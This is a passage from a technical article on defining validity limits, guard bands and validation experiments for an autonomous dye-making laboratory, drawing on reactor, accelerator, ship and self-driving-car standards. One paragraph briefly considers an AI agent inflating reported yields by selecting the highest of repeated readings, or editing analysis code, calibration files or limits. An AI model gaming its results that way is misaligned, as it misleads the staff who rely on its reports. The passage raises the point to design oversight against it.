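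More importantly, these studies tested how well software applies a contract, and the contract itself can be wrong. If the dye laboratory's staff had mistyped the temperature limit as 20 °C instead of 2.0 °C, even a perfect checker would have passed the run at 64 °C.

### Older limits with a required response

Regulators already require operators of some dangerous machines to pair limits with specified responses. The rules for accelerators, reactors and autonomous ships protect people rather than results, but they address several problems that autonomous laboratories also face.

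The US Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), an order approved on 5 August to replace a 2022 version, requires every non-exempt particle accelerator at the department's sites to have an "accelerator safety envelope". This document sets out verifiable requirements, limits and essential controls such as interlocks. For nuclear reactors, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires similar limits in every operating licence. eCFR's *Technical specifications* gives the text in force on 9 July 2026. The reactor requirements may change, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, as gHale reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

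The accelerator's envelope is based on its safety assessment, and a reactor's limits come from its safety analysis report. In an example from an NRC explanatory text, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the licence limit is 1,325. Reactor licence applicants must also summarise the reasons for each technical limit, but the summary does not become part of the binding specifications. An assurance envelope can likewise keep the evidence beside each limit, where a reviewer can find it, without letting anyone reinterpret the limit during a run.

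An activity that violates an accelerator's envelope must stop at once and be put into a safe and stable state. The same applies if staff discover a condition that reveals a violation, even if nobody noticed when it began. If DOE ordered the shutdown, its field manager must approve the restart.

The required response at a nuclear reactor depends on which limit is breached. Safety limits protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If one is exceeded, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it. A "limiting condition for operation" sets the lowest level of equipment performance needed for safe operation. If the reactor doesn't meet it, the operator must either shut down or take a remedial action that the licence already permits. One plant's specifications, published by the NRC, allow eight hours to reach hot shutdown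 and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, unless corrective measures restore a permitted condition within that time.

The limiting conditions also cover certain instruments, including those that detect serious deterioration in the reactor's pressure boundary. A reactor can therefore fail a condition only because an instrument is broken. This resembles the second kind of departure, in which nobody can show that a run met its conditions. eCFR also lists "surveillance requirements", which are the tests, calibrations and inspections that check whether the equipment still meets the limits.

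The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the *MASS Code*. Its chapter on operational context covers the operational envelope along with the fallback state, contingency plans and human oversight. A fallback state is a planned condition, such as holding position, for when the ship can't continue as intended. Ships need one because they can't simply switch themselves off in a busy channel. According to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*, the code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is still voluntary, but a mandatory version should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

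A laboratory needs fallback states for a similar reason. Cutting the power halfway through a dye synthesis would leave a hot mixture in the vial and perhaps a pipette full of solvent above it. A better fallback is to switch off the heater, empty the pipette into the solvent bottle or the waste, and park the arm.

Operators may also set a working limit inside a firmer outer limit. The revision history of Jefferson Lab's *Safety Assessment Document* records a change in December 2023 that set the administrative limit at 1.3 megawatts and the operating envelope at 1.1 megawatts. The gap allows the accelerator's power to fluctuate without reaching the outer limit. Similarly, a guard band between the acceptance limit for an instrument reading and the true limit allows for measurement error.

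The rule to stop at once fits a laboratory less well, because the staff may learn more from a dye run at 64 °C by finishing it and withholding the yield. The level of detail should also match the stakes, so one page is enough for a robot that makes dye. DOE similarly requires an analysis in proportion to a facility's hazards and complexity, and exempts many small accelerators from most of the programme.

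### An envelope for the dye laboratory

The first table below contains the laboratory's claim and its rules, and the second contains its conditions. There are two gates, one before the robot heats the reagents and one before it empties the vial. Cloudiness and coloured by-products are listed as assumptions because the staff have no check for them yet and anyone who uses a yield needs to know that.

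| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1, fixed before the first run. Staff may issue a new version between runs but may not apply it to earlier runs without a recorded review. |
| Claim | The recorded recipe, heated at the recorded set point between 40 and 80 °C, gave the reported yield in this run. |
| Not claimed | The recipe is the best one; another laboratory would get the same yield; the run was safe. |
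| Assumptions without a check | The sample is clear, and nothing in it except the dye absorbs the measured light. |
| Gate before heating | The robot heats the mixture only if the reagents are within their age limit and the thermometer has a current calibration. |
| Gate before emptying the vial | The robot empties the vial only if every check has passed. Otherwise it caps and keeps the vial. |
| Release | The software sends the yield to the optimiser only if every check has passed. After a fail or an unknown, it sends no value and alerts the staff. |
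| Fallback state | Heater off, pipette empty, arm parked. |
| Override | A named member of staff may release a held result, with a written reason that stays attached to it. |

The evidence is incomplete. The staff have calibrated the absorbance reading, but the other two limits are still judgements, and nobody has measured how wide the guard bands should be. Until someone does, the temperature and absorbance checks can only return "unknown", and the release rule holds back every yield.

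| Condition | Evidence for the limit | Record from each run | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of the warm-up until the heater switches off, the liquid is within 2.0 °C of the set point | To do: compare the thermometer with a reference from 40 to 80 °C; measure how the yield changes with temperature | Set point, every reading with its time, clock offset, calibration file | The log has no gaps, and every reading is within 2.0 °C of the set point, less the guard band |
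| The absorbance of the sample is between 0.10 and 1.50 | Done: calibration with dye solutions of known concentration. To do: measure the error of a single reading | Raw light intensities, absorbance, calibration file | The reading is between 0.10 and 1.50, less a guard band at each end |
| No reagent is more than 14 days old | To do: run one recipe with reagents of increasing age | Bottle number, date of preparation, time of dispensing | Each reagent was at most 14 days old when the robot dispensed it |

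## Listing the conditions a result depends on

The dye laboratory's envelope has three conditions and two unchecked assumptions, which the staff wrote down as they thought of them. They are less likely to miss something if they start from the claim and list everything that could make it false. Here the claim is that the recorded recipe, heated at the recorded set point, gave the reported yield in this run. An old reagent, for example, could change how much dye forms, while a cloudy sample changes the reading even if the amount of dye stays the same.

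They then give each factor one of four marks:

- Controlled: the laboratory sets it.
- Measured: the laboratory doesn't set it, but every run records it.
- Assumed: the staff rely on it without a record from each run.
- Unknown: nobody knows its value, or nobody knows whether it matters.

| Area | Factor | Mark | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Age of each reagent | Measured | The bottle number gives the date of preparation |
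| Materials | Supplier and batch of each reagent | Unknown | Impurities could slow the reaction |
| Equipment | Temperature of the liquid | Measured | The software controls only the set point |
| Equipment | Volume the pipette dispenses | Assumed | The supplier's certificate covers water, not the laboratory's solvents |
| Surroundings | Room temperature | Unknown | A cold room could cool the sample on its way to the instrument |
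| Timing | Heating time | Controlled | It starts at the end of the warm-up |
| Timing | Delay between heating and measurement | Measured | The robot logs both times, but nobody has set a limit |
| Sample | Cloudiness and coloured by-products | Assumed | The staff have no check for either |
| Software | Version of the program that converts absorbance to yield | Controlled | The staff fix it for the whole campaign |
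| AI agent | What it may change | Controlled | Only the proportions of the reagents and the set point |

The mark given to a condition can change. For example, a cheap thermometer on the wall would change room temperature from unknown to measured, although the staff would still have to find out how much it affects the result.

### Conditions hidden in ordinary instructions

Instructions that look exact can leave conditions out. Yang and colleagues give the example of "incubate for 24 hours". The 24 hours might start when the software sends the command or when the chamber temperature has settled, and one incubator manual recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set point. Some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute, and others take the force on the sample. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, that force is about 1,000 times gravity for a sample 10 cm from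 the axis and about 1,500 times gravity at 15 cm. A script can also depend on a default setting, such as how far a plate washer lowers its suction tip. The same script can then leave a different amount of liquid behind on a washer with a different default.

Software can change without anyone in the laboratory touching it. If the system uses a language model over the internet, the provider may update the model under the same name, so the staff should record the exact version wherever the provider offers one.

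The list should include an AI agent's permissions because they can change what a number means. Suppose an agent is allowed to measure each sample three times and report the highest reading. Random error alone would raise the reported value by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The staff need to state which settings the agent may choose, whether it may repeat or discard a run, and whether it may edit the analysis code, the calibration files or the limits. Checks on each command, like those that Yang and colleagues propose, can block an impossible step, but they can't reveal that an agent picked the highest of three valid readings.

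### The operational design domain

Engineers who build self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale, because cars can meet almost any conditions on the road. They describe the conditions a car is built for in an operational design domain (ODD). ASAM, a car industry standards association, quotes the definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

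ISO 34503 (2023) provides a hierarchy for writing an ODD. The main branches are scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, dust, light and radio connection; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. Conditions inside the vehicle appear only in an annex. A laboratory would need to reverse that emphasis, since most of what can spoil a dye run happens inside the equipment.

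People often confuse an operational design domain (ODD) with real-world conditions. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous terms in earlier definitions. ISO therefore uses separate names for the ODD, the target operational domain (the conditions in which people will expect the car to work) and the current operational domain (the conditions around the car now).

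Comparing the ODD with the target domain shows in advance where the system will fall short. In ASAM's example, a city has cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, and a car's ODD excludes all four, so the car is not allowed to drive itself there. The dye laboratory's target domain includes every recipe the optimiser might request. Some could make a sample that reads above 1.50, which is outside the envelope, so the staff need a planned response, such as diluting the sample and measuring it again.

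Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, traces the limits of an ODD to what a car can sense and do. Low sun can blind a camera, and ice lengthens the stopping distance. In the dye laboratory, stray light limits what the instrument can measure, and the heater's power limits how well the robot holds a temperature. Hawkins asks the manufacturer to show that the car is safe inside its ODD, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. ISO 34503 helps only with describing the ODD and leaves out test procedures and monitoring, so a well-written ODD doesn't show that the car can detect when it has left it.

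### Validity frames

An operational design domain (ODD) covers a whole driving function, but a laboratory also relies on individual models, such as the formula that converts absorbance to yield. Because a model may be valid for one purpose but not for another, a validity frame records the range in which it gives valid results for a stated property.

The idea comes from research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. In the early 1980s Bernard Zeigler introduced the "experimental frame", which describes the conditions a model faces during an experiment. Van Acker and colleagues gave the validity frame a formal structure in 2021. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, write it as

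VF = ⟨S, π, γ, map(π→S), map(γ→S), SPEC, Val, α⟩

| Part | What it records | Entry for the dye laboratory's conversion formula |
|---|---|---|
| S | The components of the model and how they connect | Calibration line, sample volume, greatest possible amount of dye |
| π | The properties the model predicts | Yield |
| γ | The influencing factors | Cloudiness, coloured by-products, temperature of the sample |
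| The two maps | Where each property and factor appears in the model | Yield is the output; no term represents cloudiness |
| SPEC | The software or hardware that runs the model | Program version, instrument |
| Val | How well the model matches reality | Agreement with known dye solutions from 0.10 to 1.50 |
| α | The activities that test its validity | Measuring known solutions, including hot and cloudy ones |

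Influencing factors are properties of the surroundings that the model can't control but that may affect its behaviour or range of validity. Biglari and Denil take the term from *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues. In the dye laboratory's frame, cloudiness is an influencing factor. The formula has no term for it, and adjusting the existing terms can't correct for it, so the staff must keep cloudy samples out or change the model.

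Biglari and Denil show the effect of an influencing factor with a simulated car deciding whether to change lanes. The software predicts where the other cars will be with x(t) = ½at² + vt + x₀, where a is acceleration, v is speed and x₀ is the starting position. A second version takes less computing because it drops the acceleration term. Both versions assume that the other cars stay in their lanes, so neither is valid once one of those cars signals a lane change. A third model simulates lane changes by every car, which takes much more computing but works whether or not a car is signalling. In the demonstration, the car changed lanes when the signal was off and stayed in its lane when the signal was on.

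The simpler formula can still be good enough for some decisions. It omits the acceleration term, so its prediction for a car accelerating at 1 m/s² is off by half a metre after one second and by eight metres after four. Biglari and Denil use the simpler formula only when both formulas lead to the same decision. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) likewise uses decisions to find a model's range of validity when nobody has stated its boundaries.

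In the dye laboratory, the range of validity also depends on which property the staff want to establish. A clear sample that reads 1.70 is too dark for a reliable yield, but the reading can still support the claim that the recipe makes dye. The staff should record the range for each property before the campaign. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* states more generally that people can reason about a model's validity only if someone recorded it explicitly at design time.

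### Conditions that software can check

Software cannot check a condition like "fresh reagents" or "normal room temperature". It needs a quantity, a unit, a limit and a period during which the condition applies. In its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs, ASAM requires units for everything except pure ratios, and a boundary that puts every situation either inside or outside the ODD. For instance, "heavy rain" could mean more than 5 mm an hour with drops wider than 1 mm. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. The format can store an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file, and a laboratory could store its envelope the same way.

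Timing conditions need similar care. The dye laboratory's check requires a temperature log with no gaps, but the staff haven't defined a gap. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, cite a safety proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. If the thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds, the staff could allow one missing reading in any six.

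Engineers often write a condition as a function c(x) that is zero or negative when the condition holds. Here x stands for everything relevant about a run, including the temperatures T(t), the set point T_set and the absorbance A. The dye laboratory's three conditions become four inequalities, because the absorbance has a limit at each end:

- c₁(x) = (largest value of |T(t) − T_set| from the end of the warm-up until the heater switches off) − 2.0 °C ≤ 0
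- c₂(x) = 0.10 − A ≤ 0
- c₃(x) = A − 1.50 ≤ 0
- c₄(x) = (age of the oldest reagent) − 14 days ≤ 0

Two more, c₅ and c₆, keep the set point between 40 and 80 °C. The permitted set contains every x for which all the inequalities hold:

X = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Suppose the run with a set point of 60 °C and a liquid at 64 °C has an absorbance of 0.90 and its oldest reagent is 9 days old. Then c₁ is +2.0 °C, c₂ is −0.80, c₃ is −0.60 and c₄ is −5 days. One positive value puts the run outside the envelope, whatever its margins on the other conditions.

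These inequalities describe the true state of the run, so the checks on instrument readings still need their guard bands.

### Why separate limits can permit a bad combination

The limits so far form a box, in which each quantity has its own range regardless of the others. A box is easy to read, but it assumes that the quantities don't interact.

In the dye laboratory, the absorbance limit depends on temperature, because warm liquid dissolves more dye than cool liquid and the robot measures each sample while it is still close to the set point. Suppose the dye stays dissolved up to an absorbance of 0.50 at 40 °C, and that this limit rises by 0.025 per degree to reach 1.50 at 80 °C. A sample that reads 1.20 is clear at 78 °C, where the limit is 1.45. At 42 °C the limit is 0.55, so a sample with the same reading is cloudy and its yield is wrong, even though both samples are inside the box formed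 by the separate temperature and absorbance ranges.

The remedy is a condition that contains both quantities:

c₇(x) = A − 0.50 − 0.025 × (T_set − 40) ≤ 0

Suspended particles raise the reading further, so this also catches samples that have already turned cloudy. If we plot set point against absorbance, the box is a rectangle, and 36% of its area is on the wrong side of the line. The staff could instead shrink the box to avoid the cloudy corner. The largest box that does so runs from 52 to 80 °C and from 0.10 to 0.80 in absorbance, and it keeps only 54% of the good area.

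ASAM's format allows conditional limits of this kind. In one of its examples, a car may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The staff can find such interactions by checking pairs of factors on their list to see whether the acceptable range of one depends on the other.

### Contracts between the parts

Equipment from different suppliers comes with separate specifications, and someone has to check that they fit together. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a part needs from its surroundings and G is what it delivers if A holds. (A here is an assumption, not an absorbance.) If B is the set of behaviours the part can produce, the part satisfies its contract when

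A ∩ B ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour that is possible while the assumption holds also meets the guarantee.

The contract for the dye laboratory's heater might be that if the room is between 18 and 26 °C, the liquid stays within 2.0 °C of the set point. The contract for the absorbance instrument might be that if the sample is clear, is between 20 and 30 °C, and has an absorbance from 0.10 to 1.50, the reported concentration is correct to within 3%. Both parts can satisfy their contracts and still produce a bad result together, because a vial that leaves the heater at 60 °C is hotter than the instrument's contract assumes. The staff can find this mismatch by comparing the two contracts before the first run. Cooling the vial to 25 °C might bring the dye out of solution, and the sample would then no longer be clear. It would be better to calibrate the instrument with hot samples.

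A contract places no requirement on a part when the contract's assumption fails. If the room cools to 10 °C, the heater still meets its contract whatever the temperature of the liquid. The laboratory therefore has to check the assumptions even if every device has a certificate of compliance.

In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) propose using contracts to choose models for simulated driving tests. Each model's contract has an assumption (A), which lists the conditions under which the model is valid enough, and a guarantee (G), which states its degree of validity. Each test's contract gives the test's operating conditions and the validity it needs. The combined models must refine the test's contract, meaning they work under at least the same conditions and guarantee at least as much. Formally, contract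 C₂ refines C₁ if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

The dye laboratory can use the same rule to check whether a new heater is a safe replacement. A heater that holds the liquid within 1.0 °C, but only in a room between 20 and 24 °C, doesn't refine the old contract, because its tighter guarantee requires a narrower range of room temperatures. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that formal reasoning becomes demanding with many variables, so a small laboratory may get most of the benefit from a table of what each device requires and guarantees.

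### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, published from 2014 to 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They treat an assumption as the link between a guarantee about a model and a guarantee about the real machine:

(the model satisfies Ĝ) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies G)

Ĝ is what someone has proved or calculated about the model, and G is the matching statement about the system in operation. If the assumptions fail, the proof may still be correct, but it no longer shows how the system will behave.

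An assumption could receive several tags, and there were 637 tags overall. Of these, 53.8% concerned the model, mainly how the researchers had simplified the system and how well the model matched it. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or interpreting sensor data, although many of the guarantees depended on good measurements. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states, which in a laboratory would include a clean vial and a pipette with no residue from the previous run.

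The survey shows which assumptions researchers leave unstated, but those assumptions are not necessarily hard to state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some sensing assumptions may have been counted under the broad tag for simplifications, and page limits may have led researchers to omit others. Even so, the dye laboratory has the same gap, since both of its unchecked assumptions are about measurement.

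Uncertainty was another weak point, because papers often gave a fixed bound without saying how likely the system was to stay within it. Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability covers variation between runs, and the outer one covers chance variation in the data used to set the limit. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the dye laboratory would claim that if it repeated its calibration many times, at least 95% of the calibrations would give a limit that works in at least 99% of runs. This claim is more informative than "accurate to 2.0 °C", but it takes more data to support.

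### A narrow envelope or a broad one

A narrow envelope needs less evidence but excludes more runs, perhaps including the best one. If the best dye recipe gives a reading of 1.30 at 75 °C, the smaller box from 52 to 80 °C would exclude it. A broad envelope keeps that recipe but requires testing more combinations of conditions. Testing every combination of three factors at three levels each takes 27 tests, and six factors take 729, although a good experimental design can reduce the number.

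Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description that covers the whole operating environment, then adding detail where it affects the vehicle. If the manufacturer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the stated conditions, it may have to restrict them further. For a new laboratory, this favours starting with a narrow envelope and widening it as evidence accumulates. The staff should also restrict the optimiser's search to that envelope where they can, because it will otherwise use runs on recipes whose results they can't release.

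The staff also have to decide how to treat conditions the envelope doesn't mention. What ASAM calls a permissive definition allows them, while a restrictive one, which ASAM recommends considering as the general default, treats them as outside the envelope. In the dye laboratory, a restrictive definition would hold back a yield obtained with a reagent from an unlisted supplier, but software can apply that rule only if someone records the supplier.

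### Factors nobody can measure

No list of conditions will be complete. ISO accepts that, in practice, an operational design domain can't cover everything a vehicle may meet, and ASAM judges completeness against a chosen reference list. The University of York's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios* requires developers to include their assumptions in the definition and warns that developers may need to monitor whether those assumptions stay true.

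*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone that kept hitting a wall although its software had no apparent fault. The designers had assumed that its position estimate was accurate. The drone had to stay at least 200 mm from the wall, but its estimate was 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm. The paper suggests recording where each assumption came from, where it is valid, how confident people are in it and what happens if it is false. The dye laboratory's entry for the clear-sample assumption might record that samples looked clear in trials at 60 °C, that the assumption is untested near 40 °C, that confidence in it is low, and that yields read too high if it is false.

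Sometimes the staff can check a condition indirectly. Cloudiness scatters light of many colours, so a second reading at a wavelength the dye doesn't absorb would reveal many cloudy samples. It wouldn't detect a by-product that absorbs only at the same wavelengths as the dye. To find one, the staff could send some samples for another analysis, such as chromatography, which separates the substances before measuring them.

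Experimenters can also hold a factor constant without knowing its value. If they use one batch of each reagent for the whole campaign, batch-to-batch changes in impurities can't explain a difference between two recipes. The result then applies to those batches, and experimenters should state that limit when they report it.

Running recipes in random order helps with slow changes in the surroundings. If humidity rises during the day while the robot works from the weakest recipe to the strongest, an effect of humidity will look like an effect of strength. Shuffling the recipes turns most of that effect into scatter. A closed loop can't shuffle everything, because each result determines the next recipe, but staff can measure a reference sample with a known value at regular intervals to check for drift.

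If a factor could plausibly reverse the conclusion and none of these methods can limit its effect, the staff should narrow the claim until it no longer depends on that factor. For instance, if the dye laboratory has no way to detect coloured by-products, it can report how much light its samples absorb but not yet how much dye they contain.

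## Setting the limits by experiment

The list of conditions includes the factors to limit but no numerical limits. Before they measure anything, the staff should decide how much error in the result is acceptable. To set each limit, they also need to know how far that factor can shift the result. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), written for companies that test medicines, suggests recording this decision in an "analytical target profile", which states what a measurement is for and how well it has to perform.

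Suppose the dye laboratory's staff want the reported yield to be within 5 percentage points of the true yield. They allow 3 points for errors in the absorbance reading, 1 for a wrong temperature and 1 for ageing reagents. If they measure how the yield varies with temperature and find that it changes by 0.5 points per °C, they can justify a temperature limit of 2.0 °C either side of the set point, because that deviation changes the yield by 1 point.

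### Validating the measurement

Validation means testing whether a measurement is good enough for its purpose. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) describes the tests that drug companies normally report to regulators. The company writes a protocol with acceptance criteria before testing, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the data.

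The **range** runs from the lowest to the highest result at which the method responds properly and is accurate and precise enough. For a straight-line calibration, the guideline recommends at least five concentrations spread across the range. The dye laboratory could use solutions with absorbances of 0.10, 0.45, 0.80, 1.15 and 1.50. The staff should also plot how far each point lies above or below the fitted line, because a curved pattern shows that a straight line is the wrong model.

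Stray light causes such a curve. If a fraction s of the incoming light reaches the detector without passing through the sample, a sample with true absorbance A gives the reading

A_read = log₁₀((1 + s) / (10⁻ᴬ + s))

With stray light (s) at 0.2%, the instrument reads 1.7% low at an absorbance of 1.50 and 3.9% low at 2.00. The staff need concentrations correct to within 3%, so they can't measure at 2.00 without a better calibration curve, while measuring at 1.50 leaves some room for random error.

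**Accuracy** is how close the results are to the true value. The guideline's example is three concentrations with three replicates each. The staff report the average recovery, which is the measured amount as a percentage of the known amount, with a confidence interval that should fit the acceptance criteria. Suppose the requirement is 97 to 103% and three replicates give recoveries of 98.1%, 99.0% and 99.9%. The average of 99.0% is within the requirement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.8 to 101.2%, so three replicates aren't enough to show that the method meets it. Nine replicates with the same average and scatter would narrow the interval to 98.3 to 99.7%.

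The test samples should resemble real ones, so the staff should add known amounts of dye to a mixture of the other ingredients, heat it and let the robot handle it as usual. They can also add likely by-products or compare some results with those from chromatography. This also tests whether other substances interfere, which the guideline calls specificity, and helps check one of the laboratory's untested assumptions.

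**Precision** is how closely repeated results agree. Repeatability is the scatter over a short time under the same conditions. The guideline calls for measuring it with at least nine determinations across the range or at least six at the normal test concentration. Intermediate precision also includes scatter from changes within one laboratory, such as different days, equipment and surroundings.

The distinction between scatter within a day and scatter between days matters when a robot can make six copies in an hour. Suppose the scatter is 0.8% within a day and 1.2% between days. A single result then has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 1.2²), or 1.4%. Averaging four copies from the same day lowers this only to 1.3%, because all four share that day's error.

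**Robustness** is how well a method keeps meeting its requirements when conditions vary as they do in normal use. Experimenters test it by deliberately changing conditions, usually while still developing the method. They also check that samples and reagents stay stable throughout the procedure.

These tests suit a simple formula, such as the dye laboratory's conversion from absorbance to yield. A learned model also needs tests of where its predictions hold. With any method, some tests may need to be repeated after a change.

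### Testing four factors in eight runs

The staff choose four factors for their robustness trial and give each a low and a high value. This makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which are the corners of the region they want to test. They run eight of these corners in a half-fraction design. They code low values as −1 and high values as +1, run all eight combinations of the first three factors, and set the fourth to the product of those three. Every run uses the same recipe, with a set point of 60 °C. The yields below are invented and leave out random scatter so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

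| Run | Liquid relative to set point | Age of reagents | Wait before measurement | Room | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 °C | 1 day | 1 min | 18 °C | 69.5% |
| 2 | +2 °C | 1 day | 1 min | 26 °C | 71.5% |
| 3 | −2 °C | 14 days | 1 min | 26 °C | 68.5% |
| 4 | +2 °C | 14 days | 1 min | 18 °C | 70.5% |
| 5 | −2 °C | 1 day | 10 min | 26 °C | 69.5% |
| 6 | +2 °C | 1 day | 10 min | 18 °C | 75.5% |
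| 7 | −2 °C | 14 days | 10 min | 18 °C | 72.5% |
| 8 | +2 °C | 14 days | 10 min | 26 °C | 70.5% |

The effect of a factor is the average yield at its high value minus the average at its low value. The four runs with warmer liquid average 72.0% and the four with cooler liquid average 70.0%, so a 4 °C difference changes the yield by 2.0 points, or 0.5 points per degree. Old reagents lower the yield by 1.0 point. At the limits of 2.0 °C and 14 days, each factor therefore changes the yield by the full one point allowed, at least for this recipe at 60 °C.

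Doing fewer runs causes a problem when factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. This design mixes each pair's interaction with that of the other two factors, as NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its statistics handbook. In every run above, the product of the codes for temperature and age equals the product of the codes for waiting time and room temperature, so the staff can't tell from the data which pair is interacting. The design also mixes the effect of each single factor with a three-factor interaction, which is usually a smaller worry.

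A chemist might guess that vials cool while they wait in a cold room, some dye comes out of solution, and the cloudiness raises the reading. To check, the staff could run the other eight corners, but NIST describes an option that needs only four more runs: repeat the runs that had one factor at its low value, but set that factor high. The staff repeat runs 1, 3, 5 and 7 with the warmer liquid and get 71.5%, 70.5%, 71.5% and 74.5%. The eight runs they now have with warmer liquid confirm the chemist's guess, because the two vials that waited ten minutes in the cold room gave 75.5% and 74.5%, while the other six gave between 70.5% and 71.5%, whatever the age of the reagents.

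The four extra runs separate the interactions without making the estimates more precise. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, each coefficient in the fitted model has a standard error of σ/√8, the same as with the original eight runs. Twelve runs in a fully balanced design would give σ/√12.

Developers can disturb the whole closed loop in a similar way. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends introducing controlled drift into a benchmark and measuring how much performance falls. The test plan in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* varies measurement noise and sampling frequency, and separately triggers faults such as displaced consumables and overheating.

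### From single ranges to a design region

ICH Q14 distinguishes two ways to state what a trial like this has established. A proven acceptable range covers one parameter while the others stay constant, and a method operable design region covers a combination of parameter ranges within which the method meets its requirements.

In the dye laboratory, someone who varied only the waiting time, in a room at 26 °C, would find that ten minutes is acceptable. Someone who varied only the room temperature, with a one-minute wait, would find that 18 °C is acceptable. Both ranges are correct, but a ten-minute wait at 18 °C still spoils the reading. A design region can leave that corner out. For example, the staff could allow a wait of up to

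1 + 1.125 × (T_room − 18) minutes

which gives one minute at 18 °C and ten at 26 °C. They have tested only the two ends of this line, so they would need some runs along it before relying on it. They would also need to record the room temperature.

Under the guideline, a company that cannot validate an entire design region must validate at least the part meant for routine use, typically a single set point or the intended operating conditions. This concession is less useful to an autonomous laboratory, because its optimiser may select any setting in the region at any time.

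Testing can still concentrate on the settings most likely to cause problems. In one of the guideline's invented examples, a method separates forms of a drug by how long they take to pass through a column. The developers model how the settings affect that time, then check the separation at the centre of the region and at the settings with the shortest and longest predicted times. The dye laboratory could similarly test the settings at which its model predicts the palest, darkest and coolest samples.

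### The guard band

The 2.0 °C limit applies to the true temperature of the liquid, but the software sees only a reading. The staff therefore need the standard uncertainty of that reading, which is the standard deviation of its likely error. Suppose the comparison with a reference thermometer contributes 0.2 °C, temperature differences within the vial another 0.2 °C, and drift between calibrations 0.1 °C. If these errors are independent, the staff add their squares:

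u = √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 °C

The usual guide to the next step is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It calls the distance between the true limit and the acceptance limit the guard band, w. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the staff accept a 5% risk at the acceptance limit, then

w = 1.64 × u = 1.64 × 0.3 °C ≈ 0.5 °C

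The acceptance limit is therefore 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 °C on either side of the set point. The factor of 1.64 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. One tail is enough even though the limit has two sides, because a liquid measured at 1.5 °C too warm is almost certainly not 2.0 °C too cold.

The 5% chance that the liquid is outside the true limit applies to a reading exactly at the acceptance limit. At a reading 1.0 °C from the set point, the chance is about 0.04%. At the reading of 61.9 °C for a set point of 60 °C, which is beyond the acceptance limit, the chance is about 37%.

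This calculation fails if the thermometer's uncertainty is too large. With a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C, subtracting 1.64 °C would give an acceptance limit of 0.36 °C, but the liquid could plausibly be above the upper limit or below the lower one. Allowing for both possibilities shrinks the acceptance limit to about 0.2 °C. The staff should also use a factor larger than 1.64 if they estimated the uncertainty from few measurements. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory with ten test samples uses 1.83.

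A guard band covers only the errors included in u, so it wouldn't have helped with the thermometer that had drifted by 4 °C. Some of the errors also persist from run to run, so borderline runs that each carry a 5% risk don't go wrong independently.

For absorbance, suppose the standard uncertainty is 0.012 at a reading of 1.50 and below 0.001 at 0.10. The same calculation gives an upper acceptance limit of 1.48, and the staff can round the lower limit up to 0.11. Once the envelope includes these limits, the temperature and absorbance checks can start to pass runs.

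### Who bears the risk

A wider guard band protects the people who use a result, but it also makes the laboratory hold back more good runs. Statisticians call the chance of accepting something outside the limit the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting something inside it the producer's risk. In the dye laboratory, the producer is the laboratory itself, and the consumers are the optimiser, which learns from the yields, and the people who read them.

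The table shows the trade-off for a thermometer with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C. The last column applies to a good run, judged on one reading, in which the liquid is 1.4 °C from the set point.

| Guard band | Acceptance limit | Chance that the liquid is outside 2.0 °C when the reading is at the acceptance limit | Chance that the good run doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 °C | 50% | 2% |
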